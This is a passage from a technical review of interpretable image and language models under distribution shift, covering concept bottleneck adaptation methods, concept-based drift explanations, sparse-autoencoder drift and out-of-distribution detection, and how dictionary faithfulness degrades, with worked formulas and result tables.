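Except on CIFAR100-C, the three adapted CBMs ended up within about two points of each other, even where they had started far apart. This suggests that CONDA mostly trains a CBM to reproduce the pseudo-labels, which helps if the CBM is worse than the classifiers supplying them and harms it if it is better. Before adaptation on CIFAR10-C, the CBM of Yeh and colleagues was more accurate than both the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe, and it lost almost five points when adapted.

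Choi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and measure it. With a better pseudo-labelling method, which lets similar images vote on each label, the adapted post-hoc CBM reached 90.1% on CIFAR10-C and 62.8% on Waterbirds. With true labels instead of pseudo-labels, it reached 95.4% on Waterbirds, but the model had just trained on the labels of the same batch, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy on new images. On CIFAR100-C, true labels gave 97.3%, above the 66.0% that the CBM had achieved on clean source images.

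The CIFAR tests used corruption level two out of five because level five damaged the pretrained network too much to provide usable pseudo-labels. On Metashift images with level-five noise, alignment and refitting together reduced the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 89.0% without adaptation to 67.6%.

The owner of a deployed model therefore has to know whether the CBM or its substitute teacher is more accurate on the new data, which requires labelled images. Fifty would usually be enough to notice a gain like the one on Waterbirds, but detecting a five-point loss could take several hundred.

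The type of shift also determines which steps are useful. In a test on one of the CBMs, alignment alone beat the full method on corrupted images and on Camelyon17. On Waterbirds and Metashift, alignment made little difference, and refitting the weights alone did about as well as the full method or better. With most of the penalty on moving the vectors removed, alignment reduced accuracy on the worse class in Waterbirds almost to zero. This fits the forest ducks example, where alignment had to distort a score that was already correct.

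*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers without concepts. Methods that update a network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations, worked well on corrupted images but were less competitive on natural shifts. None of the methods designed for CLIP made good use of changes in class frequency. A model's owner would therefore benefit from diagnosing a shift before choosing how to adapt to it.

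### Methods that followed CONDA

*Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CUDA, which adapts the model during training. It needs source images with class and concept labels, and unlabelled target images. One network computes a set of numbers for each concept, and a second uses them to predict whether an image comes from the source or the target data. The first network learns to predict concepts and classes while making the second network's task harder, which pushes source and target images towards the same representation.

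Complete alignment would be a mistake if the concepts really differ in frequency between the source and target data. Suppose 60% of source photographs and 78% of target photographs show water. If the predictions are correct on the source data and alignment forces them to have the same distribution on both, the model will predict water in only 60% of the target photographs, so at least 18% of the target photographs will have a wrong prediction for water. Xu and colleagues therefore cap the first network's reward for confusing the second network at a threshold τ, so that removing the last differences does not increase the reward.

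CUDA was tested on nine transfers between datasets. On a two-class task using birds with swapped backgrounds, an ordinary CBM was 74.8% accurate, compared with 92.9% for CUDA. For handwritten digits placed on coloured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 95.2%. The gains on transfers between skin-tone groups were smaller, about two to six percentage points.

The ordinary CBM scored 74.8%, while Choi and colleagues' post-hoc CBM scored only 32.0% on a similar swap. Xu and colleagues' concepts were labelled attributes of the birds, not scenery. The networks and training also differed, so the concept bank may explain only part of the gap, but the comparison supports the idea that a missing concept can make a CBM fragile.

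Xu and colleagues also retested CONDA and got much worse results than Choi and colleagues had reported. CONDA raised the accuracy of a post-hoc CBM from 53.1% to 70.2% on the two-class bird task, but lowered it in seven of the nine transfers. With 200 bird species, accuracy fell below 1%, probably because of poor pseudo-labels, since the zero-shot classifier recognised only about 2% of those birds. Poor pseudo-labels do not explain the results on skin images, where the zero-shot classifier was about 70% accurate and CONDA only 13–15%. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and unsuitable settings could be responsible for CONDA's poor results.

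Some methods change less of the model. He et al. (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, adapt a model to images from a new source without retraining it. They amplify useful concepts whose scores are too low on these images and mask confusing concepts whose scores are too high.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes a system that generates class weights from representations of the concepts, so an owner can replace the whole concept bank. When every concept was replaced with new phrases from a language model, the system adapted after one pass of fine-tuning. This could help an owner who discovers that the bank lacks an important concept. However, the test changed the vocabulary and not the images, and someone still has to know that the old list was inadequate.

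Adaptation can also succeed for some concepts and fail for others. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) moved a model from generated scenes of plain objects to scenes with textured surfaces. After fine-tuning, the model predicted size correctly 98.5% of the time and shape 91% of the time, but colour only 22% of the time. Averaging the three accuracies would hide the failure on colour.

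### The conflict between adapting and monitoring

Choi and colleagues did not test whether an adapted CBM can still reveal drift, but there are good theoretical reasons to doubt it. A drift monitor detects differences between source and target scores, which alignment is designed to remove. If alignment succeeds, a test on the adapted scores will find no difference, whether the original cause was a noisy camera or a new habitat.

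Under uniform alignment, as Xu and colleagues define it, the predicted concepts are statistically independent of whether an image comes from the source or the target data, so no test on those predictions could tell the two datasets apart. Their relaxed version allows some difference, but the size of that difference depends on the chosen threshold τ as well as on the data, so it would be a poor measure of drift.

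CONDA aligns scores within each class, which removes signs of a change within a class, such as waterbirds moving from lakes to forests. But if waterbirds become more common and the pseudo-labels are right, the overall share of high water scores still rises.

The refitted weights can show some changes that the scores do not. After adaptation on Waterbirds, concepts related to land began to count towards "waterbird". If the backgrounds were completely swapped in a balanced dataset, a monitor that tests each concept separately would miss the change, but comparing the old and new weights would show that the link between bird and background had reversed. This comparison is only as reliable as the pseudo-labels, which were often wrong on these images.

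Choi and colleagues present the new weights as evidence that the explanations now suit the target data, and they compare CONDA to a person correcting the model. But a person who knew that the background was irrelevant would more likely set its weight to zero. The adapted model has partly replaced one spurious correlation with its opposite, and it could fail again when waterbirds appear against water backgrounds. Its explanation would still accurately describe the faulty rule it uses.

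An owner could avoid some of this conflict by keeping the original concept bank for monitoring and adapting a copy for prediction. CONDA leaves the pretrained network unchanged, so both banks can use the same activations with little extra computation. If the original scores change a lot but alignment easily removes the change, the cause might be noise, while a large change in the weights might indicate a new relation between concepts and classes. None of these studies tested this rule. The original bank's concept vectors could also still be unstable on new data. CUDA also changes the network that computes the concepts, so the owner would have to keep a complete copy of the earlier model.

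*Tree of Concepts* (2026) builds a similar separation into a model for clinical data. The branches of a decision tree define a fixed vocabulary of concepts, and a separate part of the model predicts outcomes from them. That part can change as the relation between concepts and outcomes changes, while the concept definitions stay the same. This keeps explanations comparable over time, but the vocabulary may have no suitable concept for a new kind of patient.

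### Why correcting concepts by hand can fail

A person can correct the model's concept scores for one image instead of adapting the whole model. This may help if noise has changed the scores, but it does not help with the duck in the forest, whose scores are already right.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why corrections can fail. Many newer CBMs let extra information from the image, called leakage, reach the classifier so that they can stay accurate when the concept list is incomplete. A shift can corrupt this information, and correcting the concepts does not remove the corrupted information.

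A concept embedding model (CEM), for example, represents each concept by a list of numbers:

p c⁺(x) + (1 − p) c⁻(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and c⁺(x) and c⁻(x) are lists computed from the image. If an expert confirms that a bird in a noisy photograph has webbed feet, p becomes 1 and the classifier receives c⁺(x). But c⁺(x) is still computed from the noisy photograph, so it may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. In an ordinary CBM, the correction replaces the score with the same constant whether the photograph is clean or noisy.

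When researchers corrected all the concepts on CIFAR10, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 89.3% of the time, both on clean images and on images with added specks of black and white noise. A concept embedding model was right 90.6% of the time on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones.

Removing the leakage has a price. On bird images with only a quarter of the usual concepts, the ordinary CBM was 56.5% accurate and the CEM 74.4%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore propose MixCEM, which keeps the leakage when the model seems sure of a concept and reduces it otherwise. It splits c⁺(x) into a constant part and a part that depends on the image:

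c⁺(x) = constant + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

The same formula applies to c⁻(x), with its own constant and r(x). H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The model keeps 71% of the image-dependent part r(x) at p = 0.95, but only 3% at p = 0.6.

MixCEM matched the CEM on clean bird images, with 74.5% accuracy. On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the concepts available, correcting all of those concepts raised its accuracy from 17% to 84%, still below the 98% it reached on clean images. MixCEM was far from robust without corrections. When noise covered 5% of the pixels in the bird images, its accuracy was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the CEM.

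MixCEM relies on shifted images making it uncertain about their concepts, so a shift that makes it confidently wrong would leave the harmful information in place. Ding and colleagues' adversarial detector relied on a similar assumption, but in one of their tests the entropy fell under attack. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also point out that an expert cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

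CONDA's residual concepts might cause the same problem, although nobody has tested this. They add information missing from the original bank, and they still affect the output after a person has corrected every original score. A person could correct a residual concept named "beak" by looking at the bird. But two of the residual concepts on Waterbirds did not correspond to parts of a bird, and if these have no clear meaning, a person would not know what value to give them.

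## Explaining drift with concepts extracted from the new data

CONDA learns its residual concepts from target images, and the same idea can help explain drift. A program extracts concepts from the photographs taken before and after the change, instead of testing a list of named concepts that may lack the one that changed.

### Telling old images from new ones

*Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) explained drift by explaining a classifier that, like the one Rabanser and colleagues trained, learns to tell old items from new ones. Its predictions can be confident for items typical of one period and should be uncertain for items that occur in both. Existing explanation methods can show what the classifier relies on. For images, this approach mainly explained one picture at a time, so a person still had to look through many pictures to understand the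 drift.

*Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (Roberts, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) added concepts that summarise the whole change. (By "concept drift", they mean any change in the data distribution over time.) The method has four steps:

1. Pass all the images through a pretrained network and take the activations from a layer where none are negative.
2. Train a classifier h to predict from these activations whether an image comes from before or after the drift.
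3. Cut the images into patches and split the patches' activations into concepts, separately for each period. Join the two sets of concepts into one bank.
4. For each image, measure how much each concept affects the output of h, and then summarise the results for each period.

### Splitting activations into concepts

The techniques for steps 3 and 4 come from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a method for explaining image classifiers. It extracts concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Let A be a table with one row of activations per patch. NMF looks for two smaller tables, U and V, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

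‖A − UVᵀ‖²

Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a patch contains. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, which is usually far smaller than the number of neurons.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and NMF finds the concept vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A patch with activations (4, 3, 3) is then exactly two parts of the first concept and one part of the second:

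2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3)

Because no number is negative, the method can only add concepts together. A method without this restriction might describe the patch as a large amount of one concept minus some of another, which is harder to picture. The restriction also tends to set many amounts to zero, so each patch needs only a few concepts.

For a new image, the program keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best rebuild the image's activations. An ordinary concept score depends on only one concept vector, but in NMF, adding a concept to the bank can change the amounts of all the others.

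Fel and colleagues note that the solution is generally not unique and that the usual algorithm finds only a local optimum. Running it again from a different starting point may therefore produce different concepts. Joining two banks can also duplicate a concept. If timber wolves appear in both periods, each bank may contain its own slightly different "timber wolf" vector. The program might then assign old wolves to one vector and new wolves to the other, making an unchanged animal look like part of the drift. Roberts and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

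### Ranking the concepts

To find out which concepts matter to the classifier h, the program multiplies each concept's amount in an image by a mask, a random number between 0 and 1. It rebuilds the activations from the reduced amounts, passes them to h, and repeats this with many sets of masks. If the output varies a lot when one concept's mask changes, that concept is important. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) had already used this kind of analysis to explain image classifiers.

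The total Sobol index of concept i expresses this as a share of the variance in the output Y:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y given all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every mask except mᵢ is fixed. If Y = 4m₁ + 2m₂, the indices are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2. If Y = m₁m₂, each concept matters only when the other is present, and both indices are 4/7. These two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

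Sobol indices suit the random forest that Roberts and colleagues used for h because they need only the classifier's outputs. TCAV needs gradients, and a random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere because its output changes in jumps. Fel and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings of concepts on more than 100,000 images classified by a neural network. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class output faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

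The indices have no sign, so a high index for "snow" does not show whether snow is evidence for the old or the new period. They are also zero for any concept absent from an image, because multiplying zero by a mask changes nothing. If lakes disappear from the new photographs, "lake" can explain why h recognises an old photograph, but not why it recognises a new one.

To tell whether a concept is associated with the old or the new data, Roberts and colleagues compute the share of old images and the share of new images in which it has the highest index. If "lake" has the highest index in 45% of old photographs and 5% of new ones, it is a sign of the old period. They show these shares in a chart they call the Concept² Drift Distribution.

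The shares also define a simple model. It finds the most important concept in an image and predicts the period in which that concept more often ranks first.

### Wolves, foxes and food

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on two streams of 500 images, one showing six classes of food-related items and the other showing various wolves and foxes. They randomly assigned each class to the old period, the new period or both, and repeated this 50 times. A ResNet trained on ImageNet supplied the activations, and NMF extracted 10 concepts from each period.

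The table gives the average accuracy at predicting the period, then the share of predictions that match those of the full classifier h. In the last two rows, h receives activations rebuilt from the concepts.

| Model | Food: accuracy | Food: agreement with h | Wolves and foxes: accuracy | Wolves and foxes: agreement with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full classifier h | 0.815 | – | 0.790 | – |
| One-concept model | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.772 | 0.848 |
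| h, using only the top concept | 0.764 | 0.850 | 0.751 | 0.851 |
| h, using all 20 concepts | 0.773 | 0.889 | 0.767 | 0.886 |

An accuracy of about 0.8 is close to the best possible if each class is equally likely to get each of the three roles. About a third of the images then belong to classes that did not change, and h can only guess their period, so the maximum accuracy is about 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. However, Roberts and colleagues do not mention a held-out test set, so the figures may partly reflect images on which h was trained.

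The one-concept model loses only two or three points, which suggests that a single concept per image is often enough to describe these changes. But it summarises h and can't replace it, because the program has to run h on each image to find the most important concept. In the last row, about one in nine predictions changed when h could use only the 20 concepts, so the concepts omit some of what h relies on.

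These tests changed only which classes were present. Tests of separate concepts miss a complete swap of backgrounds in a balanced bird dataset. A chart of the single most important concepts might barely show the swap either, unless NMF had extracted a combined concept such as "duck in a forest".

In one example, red wolves and Arctic foxes appeared only before the drift, white wolves and grey foxes only after it, and other animals in both periods. The three concepts that the chart showed only before the drift represented the body of a red wolf and the head and fur of an Arctic fox. The three found only after it represented the head and body of a white wolf and the body of a grey fox. Two concepts common to both periods represented the faces of a timber wolf and a red fox.

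This is what an owner would want to see, but Roberts and colleagues knew which animals they had moved when they interpreted the patches. The wolf and fox images also suit the network because they come from ImageNet, on which it was trained. Accuracy was similar on the food items, which is reassuring because they belong to no ImageNet class.

The method assumes a single change at a known time, which a drift detector must supply. If the detector reacts late, some new images end up in the "before" set and make the two sets harder to tell apart. If ducks move gradually from lakes to forests over a year, no date separates the periods cleanly. The pretrained network is also fixed, and NMF cannot recover a property that its activations do not represent. Roberts and colleagues leave closer examination of this assumption to future work.

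### Comparing features across large datasets

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares two image sets with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of extracting a small bank of concepts for each comparison. It passes every image through CLIP and then through an SAE that other researchers had trained. For each SAE feature, it makes a histogram of the feature's values in each set and measures how much the two histograms differ.

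The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the two histograms and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P ln(P/M) over the histogram's bins. JSD is 0 for identical histograms and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, when they do not overlap.

Suppose a feature responds to water and takes only the values 0 and 2.

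| Feature value | Old photographs (P) | New photographs (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |

KL(P‖M) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

KL(Q‖M) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.072

The JSD is the average of these, 0.063. To find the direction of the change, the program subtracts the new mean from the old one, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The difference is positive, so water was more common in the old photographs. The program does this for every feature and lists those with the highest JSD in each direction.

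The sign is less useful when a distribution spreads out. If a feature is always 1 in the old photographs, and 0 or 2 equally often in the new ones, the JSD is at its maximum but the difference in means is zero.

An SAE has far more features than the 20 concepts Roberts and colleagues use, but its dictionary is still fixed before the comparison. Flora and colleagues therefore add a second method for differences the dictionary does not cover. Like Roberts and colleagues, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then use one model to caption the ten images most typical of each set and a language model to describe how the captions differ.

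### How well the comparison works

Flora and colleagues built a benchmark, Noisy-Diff, from the photograph collection COCO. One pair of image sets shows dogs in many settings, but only the first set includes dogs with surfboards and only the second includes dogs with motorcycles. The distinguishing images make up about 5% to 50% of a set.

Each answer's score is the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the correct word, and only the best of five answers counts. On 90 pairs, SAE features averaged 0.548. VisDiff, an earlier method that captions a random sample of images, averaged 0.298 and took 5.4 hours, compared with 0.96 for SAE features. Combining three SAE features with two VisDiff descriptions raised the average to 0.678. Scores from SAE features hardly depended on how rare the distinguishing images were, while VisDiff did worse when they were rarer.

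Flora and colleagues also split the about 1.3 million training images of ImageNet into two halves and removed a different group of classes from each. Computing the activations took about ten hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor, and each comparison took a few minutes. The average similarity was 0.41.

These similarities are hard to interpret on their own. When the correct answer was "horse", "pasture" scored 0.58, so an average of 0.55 is about what related words would score. By a stricter measure, the exact word was among the top five answers only 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.2% for GSCLIP, another earlier method. On Metashift, with a list of 66 possible answers, LatentDiff's first answer was correct 46% of the time and GSCLIP's 30%.

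All the benchmark pairs had a known difference, so the results do not show how the method behaves when the data has not changed. A ranking by JSD always puts some feature first, much as the concept shift scores of Wijaya and colleagues always sum to one. An owner could split the old photographs at random and compare the halves to see how large the highest JSD can be by chance.

Methods that describe differences in words do run this risk. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model pictures from two sets and asked what differed. When they had shuffled the sets so thoroughly that no statistical difference remained, the model still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because it detected two kinds of picture and attributed them to the two sets. A version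 that checked each proposed difference against all the images avoided most of these errors. Its first answer was right 56–73% of the time on the original sets, but none of their methods reliably found very rare differences. That is a serious gap for driving, since ambulances account for only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles in one of the datasets.

### Unfamiliar images, one at a time

Two papers from 2026 use SAE features to decide whether a single image is out-of-distribution. Both methods learn the dictionary only from the training data, so they can detect that an image does not fit the usual pattern of features, but they have no new feature for whatever makes it unusual.

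Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained an SAE with 7,680 features on the vector that a vision transformer uses to summarise an image. For each ImageNet class, they averaged each feature's value over the class's training images and kept the 15% of features with the highest averages. When the transformer assigned a new image to that class, they took the image's values for those features and the class averages, rescaled each list to sum to one, and computed the KL divergence between the two.

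With three features, a class might have the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A typical member with (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a divergence of 0.01, while an unfamiliar image with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has 0.27. Oh and colleagues observed that unfamiliar images usually activate a class's main features more weakly, but the rescaling removes information about overall strength, so an image that activates every feature half as strongly as a typical member would get the same score as that member.

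*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) trains a separate SAE at each of four layers. Its score, SAID, is the cosine similarity between an image's feature values and the average values for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. On eight datasets of unfamiliar images, SAID averaged an AUC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. With a ResNet-50, SAID averaged 0.896 and the best alternative 0.893.

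Three of those eight datasets contain handwritten digits, medical scans and pictures of clothing, which are easy to tell apart from ImageNet photographs. The next table covers only the five datasets that both papers used, with the same type of vision transformer. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. MDS++ and RMDS++ measure the distance to class averages without an SAE, and their figures come from Oh and colleagues.

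| Detector | Uses an SAE | Average AUC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | yes | 0.873 | 41.0% |
| SAID | yes | 0.889 | 38.8% |
| MDS++ | no | 0.887 | 39.5% |
| RMDS++ | no | 0.885 | 40.3% |

The differences are small, and a later run of MDS++ in *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gave 0.879 and 41.2%. SAE features therefore seem about as good for detection as the activations. At this threshold, all four detectors accept about 40% of unfamiliar images. On the hardest dataset, SSB-Hard, they accept more than 80%.

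SAE features can still help locate a shift. Karmacharya and colleagues found that SAID separated corrupted photographs and textures from ordinary ImageNet images better at earlier layers, while drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes were easiest to separate at the last layer. An owner who sees a mismatch mainly at early layers might check the camera before looking for new kinds of birds.

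Shin and Kim instead took the 16 most active SAE feature directions for each class and measured how unusual an image was along them. In all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks, adding this measure improved the AUC for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. But directions from principal component analysis, which needs no SAE, did slightly better on two of the three main networks. Shin and Kim also say they do not claim that people can interpret the features. A detector's success is thus weak evidence that its features correspond to concepts.

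### Putting names to the features

If feature 4,012 has become rarer, the owner of a bird classifier also needs to know what that feature represents. Roberts and colleagues show the patch that contains most of a concept and leave the reader to name it. Fel and colleagues tested whether such groups of patches look coherent by asking people to find the odd one out among five. Machine-learning experts succeeded 70% of the time and others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing.

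People also cannot always use a concept they are shown. In another test, people learned to predict the answers of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. They were right 91–97% of the time with concept explanations and 56–66% without. For a classifier that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, the explanations did not help: accuracy was 49–57% with them and 59–62% without. Someone diagnosing the change involving wolves and foxes described above might have the same difficulty with similar species.

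Naming features automatically saves work but introduces errors. LatentDiff compares each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for 20,000 common English words and names the feature after the closest ones. On ImageNet, this produced "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective covers. These near misses are understandable when the right answer is known, but an owner who doesn't know it might look for builders instead of buildings.

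Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 name each feature from the training images that activated it most. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the names of an image's most active features fitted the image. Names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar or corrupted ones, and the gap was larger at later layers. For example, a feature named "webbed feet" may become active in a new photograph that contains no feet. The name may have been too narrow, or the feature may respond differently to the new data, which would make the dictionary itself less faithful. GPT-5.5 judged names it had written itself, so a person might have disagreed with some of its judgments.

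### Changes that the deployed model ignores

A correctly named difference between the old and new data may still be irrelevant to the deployed model. The classifier h from Roberts and colleagues only has to separate old images from new ones, so it will use any feature that helps. If a new camera adds a faint border to every photograph, "border" could top the list even if the bird classifier ignores it. LatentDiff's features come from CLIP, which may represent properties that the deployed model does not use.

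In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026), the effect of drift on fraud detection seems to have depended on the model. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features in the payment data had shifted significantly in each of four later periods, yet a random forest trained to detect fraud showed no significant loss of performance. A detector trained without fraud labels got worse on the same data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, although changes in how common fraud was may explain part of the drop.

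Truetsch and colleagues compared pictures of pedestrians in Boston and Singapore, as a company might before moving its self-driving cars to a new city. Five of the eight highest-ranked differences concerned construction sites and their workers, who were more common in the Singapore pictures. These differences are a reason to test how well the cars' perception system detects construction workers, since the list does not show whether the system has trouble with them.

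If the drift classifier and the deployed bird classifier use the same pretrained network, the owner could reuse the extracted concepts. Computing the Sobol indices again, with the bird classifier's output in place of h, would show which of the changed concepts also affect its predictions. None of these studies tried this. The owner would still need labelled photographs to tell whether a concept that ranks high for both classifiers is causing errors, because a model can be right to depend on a feature whose frequency has changed, such as webbed feet.

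## How distribution shift makes a learned dictionary less faithful

An SAE can find features that nobody thought to list, but its dictionary usually stays fixed after training. If new inputs produce activations unlike the ones the SAE was trained on, its features may describe those activations badly, much as a concept vector may not work on new photographs.

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector of activations for each token at every layer, so SAEs work on text as they do on images. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that an ideal dictionary must satisfy on the data it describes. One condition is that no feature is active only when some other feature is active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data but failed them more and more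 as the test data became less similar to it.

### When the main directions turn

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric explanation. A few directions in activation space usually carry most of the energy, meaning the average squared length of the activations. To find them, Lim and colleagues compute the second-moment matrix

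M = average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ

and take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These span the active subspace. Let Πₛ and Πₜ be the matrices that project an activation onto the active subspaces of the source and target data.

The dictionary has a leading subspace too, spanned by the r directions along which its feature directions are most concentrated (the top left singular vectors of the decoder D). Let Π be the projection onto it. An SAE fitted to source activations should have Π close to Πₛ. When a shift changes M, the active subspace turns and the frozen dictionary stays where it was. Lim and colleagues call the resulting distance the faithfulness gap:

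Δ = ‖Πₜ − Π‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap runs from 0, when the subspaces coincide, to √(2r), when they are at right angles.

In an example layer with two neurons and r = 1, the source activations lie mostly along (1, 0), and so does the dictionary. The shift turns the main direction by 30 degrees, to (0.87, 0.5). If an activation has length 1 along the new direction, its projection onto the old one has length cos(30°) = 0.87, so it loses sin²(30°) = 25% of its squared length. The gap is √(2 × 0.25) = 0.71.

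### What the bounds say

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how far the active subspace can turn:

‖Πₜ − Πₛ‖ ≤ (2/γₛ) ‖Mₜ − Mₛ‖

Here γₛ is the difference between the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues of Mₛ. A large turn therefore requires either a large change in the second moments or source data with no clear division between strong and weak directions.

The other bound links the gap to lost information. Let L(Π) be the average squared length that target activations lose when projected with Π. Then

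(γₜ/2) Δ² ≤ L(Π) − L(Πₜ) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ²

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Mₜ, and γₜ is its eigenvalue difference at r. The middle term is the avoidable loss, compared with the best subspace of the same size. If γₜ is above zero, any gap costs something, and a small gap costs little.

Suppose the eigenvalues in the two-neuron layer are 4 and 1 both before and after the shift. The new main direction loses 1 on average, and the old one loses 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.75, so the avoidable loss is 0.75. Both sides of the inequality also equal 0.75, because the limits coincide in two dimensions. The bound on turning is much looser and rules out nothing in this example, because it allows a gap of up to 1.41, the largest possible between two lines.

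Neither bound covers everything an SAE can do. The SAE for GPT-2 Small in these experiments has 24,576 feature directions for activations with 768 entries, and it can probably rebuild much of what lies outside its leading subspace. High energy in a direction also does not prove that the model uses it. Lim and colleagues note that the leading directions in their toy network need not be the ones that affect the output.

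### How large the gap was

Lim and colleagues measured the gap in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained an SAE and a transcoder, a similar network that reconstructs a block's output from its input. The target texts were web pages collected after the model's training data ended, companies' financial filings, and prompts that tend to make a model hallucinate (state falsehoods). With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

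| Dictionary | Source text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The explanation fits the transcoders fairly well but the SAEs less well, because the SAEs' dictionaries were already so badly misaligned on source text that the shift could not misalign them much further.

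Experiments on synthetic data also suggest that SAE dictionaries can be wrong before any shift, and that a shift can expose errors the source data had hidden. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built data from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) found that SAEs failed on new combinations of familiar features, the equivalent of moving ducks from lakes to forests. Replacing the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination for each input did not fix this, but the same search with the true dictionary was nearly perfect, so the paper attributes the failure to the learned directions.

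### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), Lim and colleagues' remedy, changes only the decoder and needs no labels. It begins by rotating the dictionary into the target data's active subspace:

D′ = Uₜ R Uᵀ D

The columns of U are the dictionary's r leading directions, and the columns of Uₜ are the target data's r leading directions. Multiplying by Uᵀ discards whatever lies outside the dictionary's leading subspace. R is the rotation (or reflection) that keeps D′ as close as possible to D. In the two-neuron example, this step turns the dictionary by 30 degrees.

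GAE then refits the decoder with ridge regression. It keeps the feature values z that the old encoder computes for the new inputs, and fits a decoder and constant that approximately reconstruct the new activations from z. The regression also penalizes decoders that leave the target subspace or move far from D′.

The refit used 2,048 activation vectors. For GPT-2, one run took 0.5 seconds, while retraining on 100 million tokens took about 39 minutes. For Pythia, one run took 2.9 seconds and retraining took about four hours. GAE's times exclude the search for good settings, which Lim and colleagues repeated for each kind of target text.

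### Did explanations become more faithful?

Their main measure of faithfulness, normalised comprehensiveness, tests whether the features that seem most important really affect the output. Replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and record the output for the target token. Then remove the 32 most important features, and finally remove all of them. The score is

(full output − output without the top 32) / |full output − output without any features|

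If the three outputs are 10, 4 and 2, the score is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. If removing the top 32 features lowers the output to 0 instead of 4, the score is 10/8 = 1.25, because the remaining features reduce the output for the token. Lim and colleagues count higher scores as better throughout, although it is not obvious that a dictionary scoring 1.6 is more faithful than one scoring 1.

The table gives the scores for transcoders. "Source text" is new text from the same collection as the model's training data.

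| Model and text | Original | Retrained | SAEBoost | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, source text | 1.011 | – | – | 1.109 |
| GPT-2, newer web text | 1.017 | 1.118 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.034 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, hallucination prompts | 0.737 | 0.528 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia, source text | 0.746 | – | – | 0.820 |
| Pythia, newer web text | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.296 | 1.354 |
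| Pythia, financial filings | 0.828 | 0.821 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, hallucination prompts | 1.021 | 1.393 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

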